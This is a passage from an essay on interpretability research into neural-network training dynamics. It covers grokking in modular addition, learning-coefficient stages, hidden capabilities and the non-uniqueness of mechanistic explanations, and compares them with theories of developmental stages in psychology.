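where k is the number of times the hand goes round while the numbers run from 0 to 113. This cosine has its highest value, 1, when c is correct. But one value of k is not enough in practice. If k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost exactly one full turn. If k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers called its key frequencies, and added up the results. Only the correct answer does well on all five.

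To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the key frequencies made the loss much higher. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so what remained of the other components was slightly harming performance. The researchers also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas that their account predicted, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

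They could then see how much of the mechanism was already there at earlier checkpoints. At each one, they calculated how well the network did using only the key frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training sums without them. The results divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training sums without using the key frequencies |
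| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network relied on the key frequencies more and more, but did no better on new sums |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and accuracy on new sums jumped |

The mechanism therefore grew for about 8,000 passes with no sign of it in the test scores. According to Nanda and colleagues, the scores jumped when training removed the memorised answers. Training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's parameters, and the adding mechanism needs smaller parameters than memorisation does. The networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and never did without it or a similar penalty. With enough training data, accuracy on old and new sums rose together.

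Here a gradual cause had an abrupt effect, as in the cusp model of child development, but the researchers could measure the cause directly. The three phases are convenient divisions of a gradual process, so they only weakly support stages in Piaget's sense. The researchers also had to know which frequencies the finished network would use to calculate these measures, and even then they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

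### Capabilities that ordinary prompts do not show

Nanda and colleagues' network already had a nearly complete method for adding while it was still failing its test. Similarly, a model may have a capability that ordinary prompts do not elicit. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), by Core Francisco Park and colleagues, examines this in diffusion models, which generate images. The researchers tracked how a model learned to control concepts such as colour and size. During training, the images suddenly began to change in a new direction, and the researchers proposed that this marks the arrival of a hidden capability. They could get the model to produce the right images before ordinary prompts did, either by altering its internal activity or by using unusually strong prompts.

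They describe this as a difference between competence and performance, a distinction Harding and Sharadin also use. A sceptic could object that the alteration supplied the missing ability instead of revealing it. Researchers can test this objection by trying the same alteration at earlier checkpoints. If it fails there and works later, the network must have learned something in between, even though its ordinary answers had not changed.

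### Dividing training into stages

Olsson and Nanda and their colleagues studied particular mechanisms. Other researchers have tried to find stages without knowing in advance what a network is learning. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a network's performance constrains its parameters. The coefficient is low when many small changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged.

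If a network has one parameter, w, and its loss is w², the loss stays below a small number ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2). If its loss is w⁴, the range has width 2ε^(1/4). The exponent, 1/2 or 1/4, is the local learning coefficient. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of only about 3, because w⁴ is flatter near its lowest point. For a network with many parameters, the definition uses volume instead of width. Researchers can't calculate this volume directly for a real network, so they make small random changes to its parameters and measure how much the loss rises on average.

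Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while they trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The coefficient rose and fell, with brief plateaus between, and they treated each plateau as a boundary between stages. They used other measurements to see what had changed in each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
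| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token formed |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The researchers set the boundaries using the coefficient alone, yet most of the stages matched changes they detected in other ways. They found similar boundaries when they repeated the training with different random seeds. This is better evidence for stages than a smooth curve divided after looking at the test scores. The coefficient is still not wholly independent of behaviour, because it depends on the loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. But it reflects how the loss responds to changes in the parameters, which could not be found by testing the unaltered model.

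The stages call for caution, partly because some of the preparation for a stage happens before its boundary. The heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to work together in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's answers changed. The fifth stage may contain an unidentified change, or it may not correspond to anything important. Hoogland and colleagues have not shown that changes in the coefficient cause the other changes, and they expect larger models to change more gradually.

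In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a hidden Markov model, a simpler relative of the model that Anderson and colleagues fitted to EEG recordings, to divide training into stages. At each checkpoint, they calculated 14 statistics, such as the average size of the network's parameters. The model assumes that the network is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics. From 40 training runs for each task, they estimated the states and how likely the network is to move from one to another. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion.

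On modular addition, different runs took different routes. Fast learners went straight from state 1 to state 3, where they solved new sums. Slower ones first went through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2. Hu and colleagues called a state a detour if some runs skipped it and those that spent longer in it took longer to learn. On an image-classification task, all 40 runs took the same route, but the networks took different routes when the researchers removed two features that stabilise training. Adding a stabilising feature to networks that grok greatly shortened the delay before they could solve new examples.

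The order of states in a network can therefore depend on how researchers train it as well as on what it learns. In Piaget's invariant sequence, children could develop at different speeds but could not skip stages or take detours.

A hidden Markov model will divide a training run into states whether or not the run has natural divisions. In the image-classification runs, the average size of the parameters increased from each state to the next, so the states may be parts of one continuous change. Lubke and Neale showed that fitting a model that allows only separate classes can produce such classes even when the population varies smoothly. Researchers would have to compare the hidden Markov model with one that lets the network change continuously to show that the states are real.

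### Stages from one layer to the next

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, which might form stages like those psychologists look for in reaction times. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose four such stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, based on experiments with eight models. In the first, the model combines each token with information from nearby text. In the second, it builds up information about the task and the things the text mentions. In the third, it begins to turn this information into predictions of the next token. In the last, it removes irrelevant information and sharpens the final probabilities.

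The researchers deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones to test how much the layers depend on their order. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy. If each layer had to finish a distinct job before the next could start, these changes should have ruined the result. The models held up partly because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so later layers still receive most of the information if one layer is missing.

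This robustness fits the idea that a stage covers several layers that do similar work, but it also fits a gradual change from one kind of processing to another with no boundaries, like the overlapping processes in McClelland's cascade model. The four-stage hypothesis predicts more specifically that swapping two layers should do more damage if they belong to different stages. Lad and colleagues also describe a phase transition about halfway through the models, where internal activity starts to resemble predictions of particular words. A sharp change there would be better evidence of a boundary than the deletion tests.

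### Reading a network and changing it

Measurements from inside a network can provide the independent measurement needed, though some do so better than others. Many researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and found that it quickly acquired many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. Their evidence came from the network's internal activity rather than the quality of its moves.

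A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the part that first encodes the numbers represented six frequencies strongly, but later parts made significant use of only five. A probe could have read the sixth frequency, although it had little effect on the network's answers. A powerful probe may even compute the information itself from simpler information in the network.

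To find out what a network uses, researchers need to intervene by changing something inside it and observing how its behaviour changes. Eronen's worry about fat-handed interventions, which change several variables at once, is less serious here than in psychology, because a researcher can remove one attention head and leave every other parameter unchanged.

Interventions can still mislead. Removing a head may cause internal activity that never occurs in normal use, and the network may fail for that reason. Removing a part that normally matters may also do little harm if other parts compensate for it. Models can lose a whole layer and keep most of their accuracy, so a harmless removal is weak evidence that a part does nothing.

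Explanations based on a network's internals can also be circular. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in large models by how the heads behave on repeated random tokens, because the parameters were too difficult to analyse directly. Saying that a model can repeat random tokens because it has induction heads therefore comes close to restating the test that identified them. The claim that the same heads also help with other kinds of in-context learning is not circular, because it could easily be false.

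Most of the detailed evidence comes from networks far smaller than the leading commercial models, but researchers are developing methods that need less manual work. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a way to build one list of internal features for several checkpoints of a language model, so that researchers can see which features appear early and which appear late. One early feature responds to the letters "ans" in words such as "vans". Some other features in the study had no clear interpretation, so researchers may detect a change automatically without knowing what has changed.

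### Several explanations of one behaviour

Even complete access to a small network may not lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks that calculated simple logical functions and were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation of a certain kind. They found that several circuits within one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms could match its internal activity.

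Consider a network that outputs yes if exactly one of its two inputs is on. It might check whether at least one input is on and whether both are on, and output yes if the first is true and the second is false. Or it might check whether only the left input is on and whether only the right one is on, and output yes if either is true. The two methods always give the same answer but take different intermediate steps. Looking for those steps inside the network may not show which method it uses, because if it has several internal units, some combinations of them may match the steps of one method while other combinations match those of the other. Researchers can therefore be unable to choose between explanations even when they have all the candidates, which is a different problem from van Fraassen's worry that scientists might not have thought of the true one.

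One reply is that these networks are too simple to be a fair test. A function of two binary inputs has only four possible cases, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition had to fit 12,769 sums and predict the effects of removing frequencies or replacing neurons. But a larger network also contains many more circuits that might fit by chance, so complexity could make the problem worse.

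Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control a network. This is reasonable for many practical purposes. An engineer who wants to reduce in-context learning in a small model can remove its induction heads, even if someone else could describe the circuit differently. Someone proposing a theory of stages needs stricter tests, because they claim to know what happens inside the network and not just how to change its behaviour. For example, two explanations that fit a finished network equally well may differ about which parts had to form first, and researchers can check this against the checkpoints.

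Different networks can also learn different methods for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how researchers changed the training settings for modular addition and got networks that used a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues had found. They named the new method Pizza, and the earlier one became known as Clock. The paper proposes that networks trained on this task share a more abstract algorithm. If they do, "can do modular addition" could name one capability that different circuits carry out in different ways. If they don't, two networks with the same perfect score might have little in common beyond their answers.
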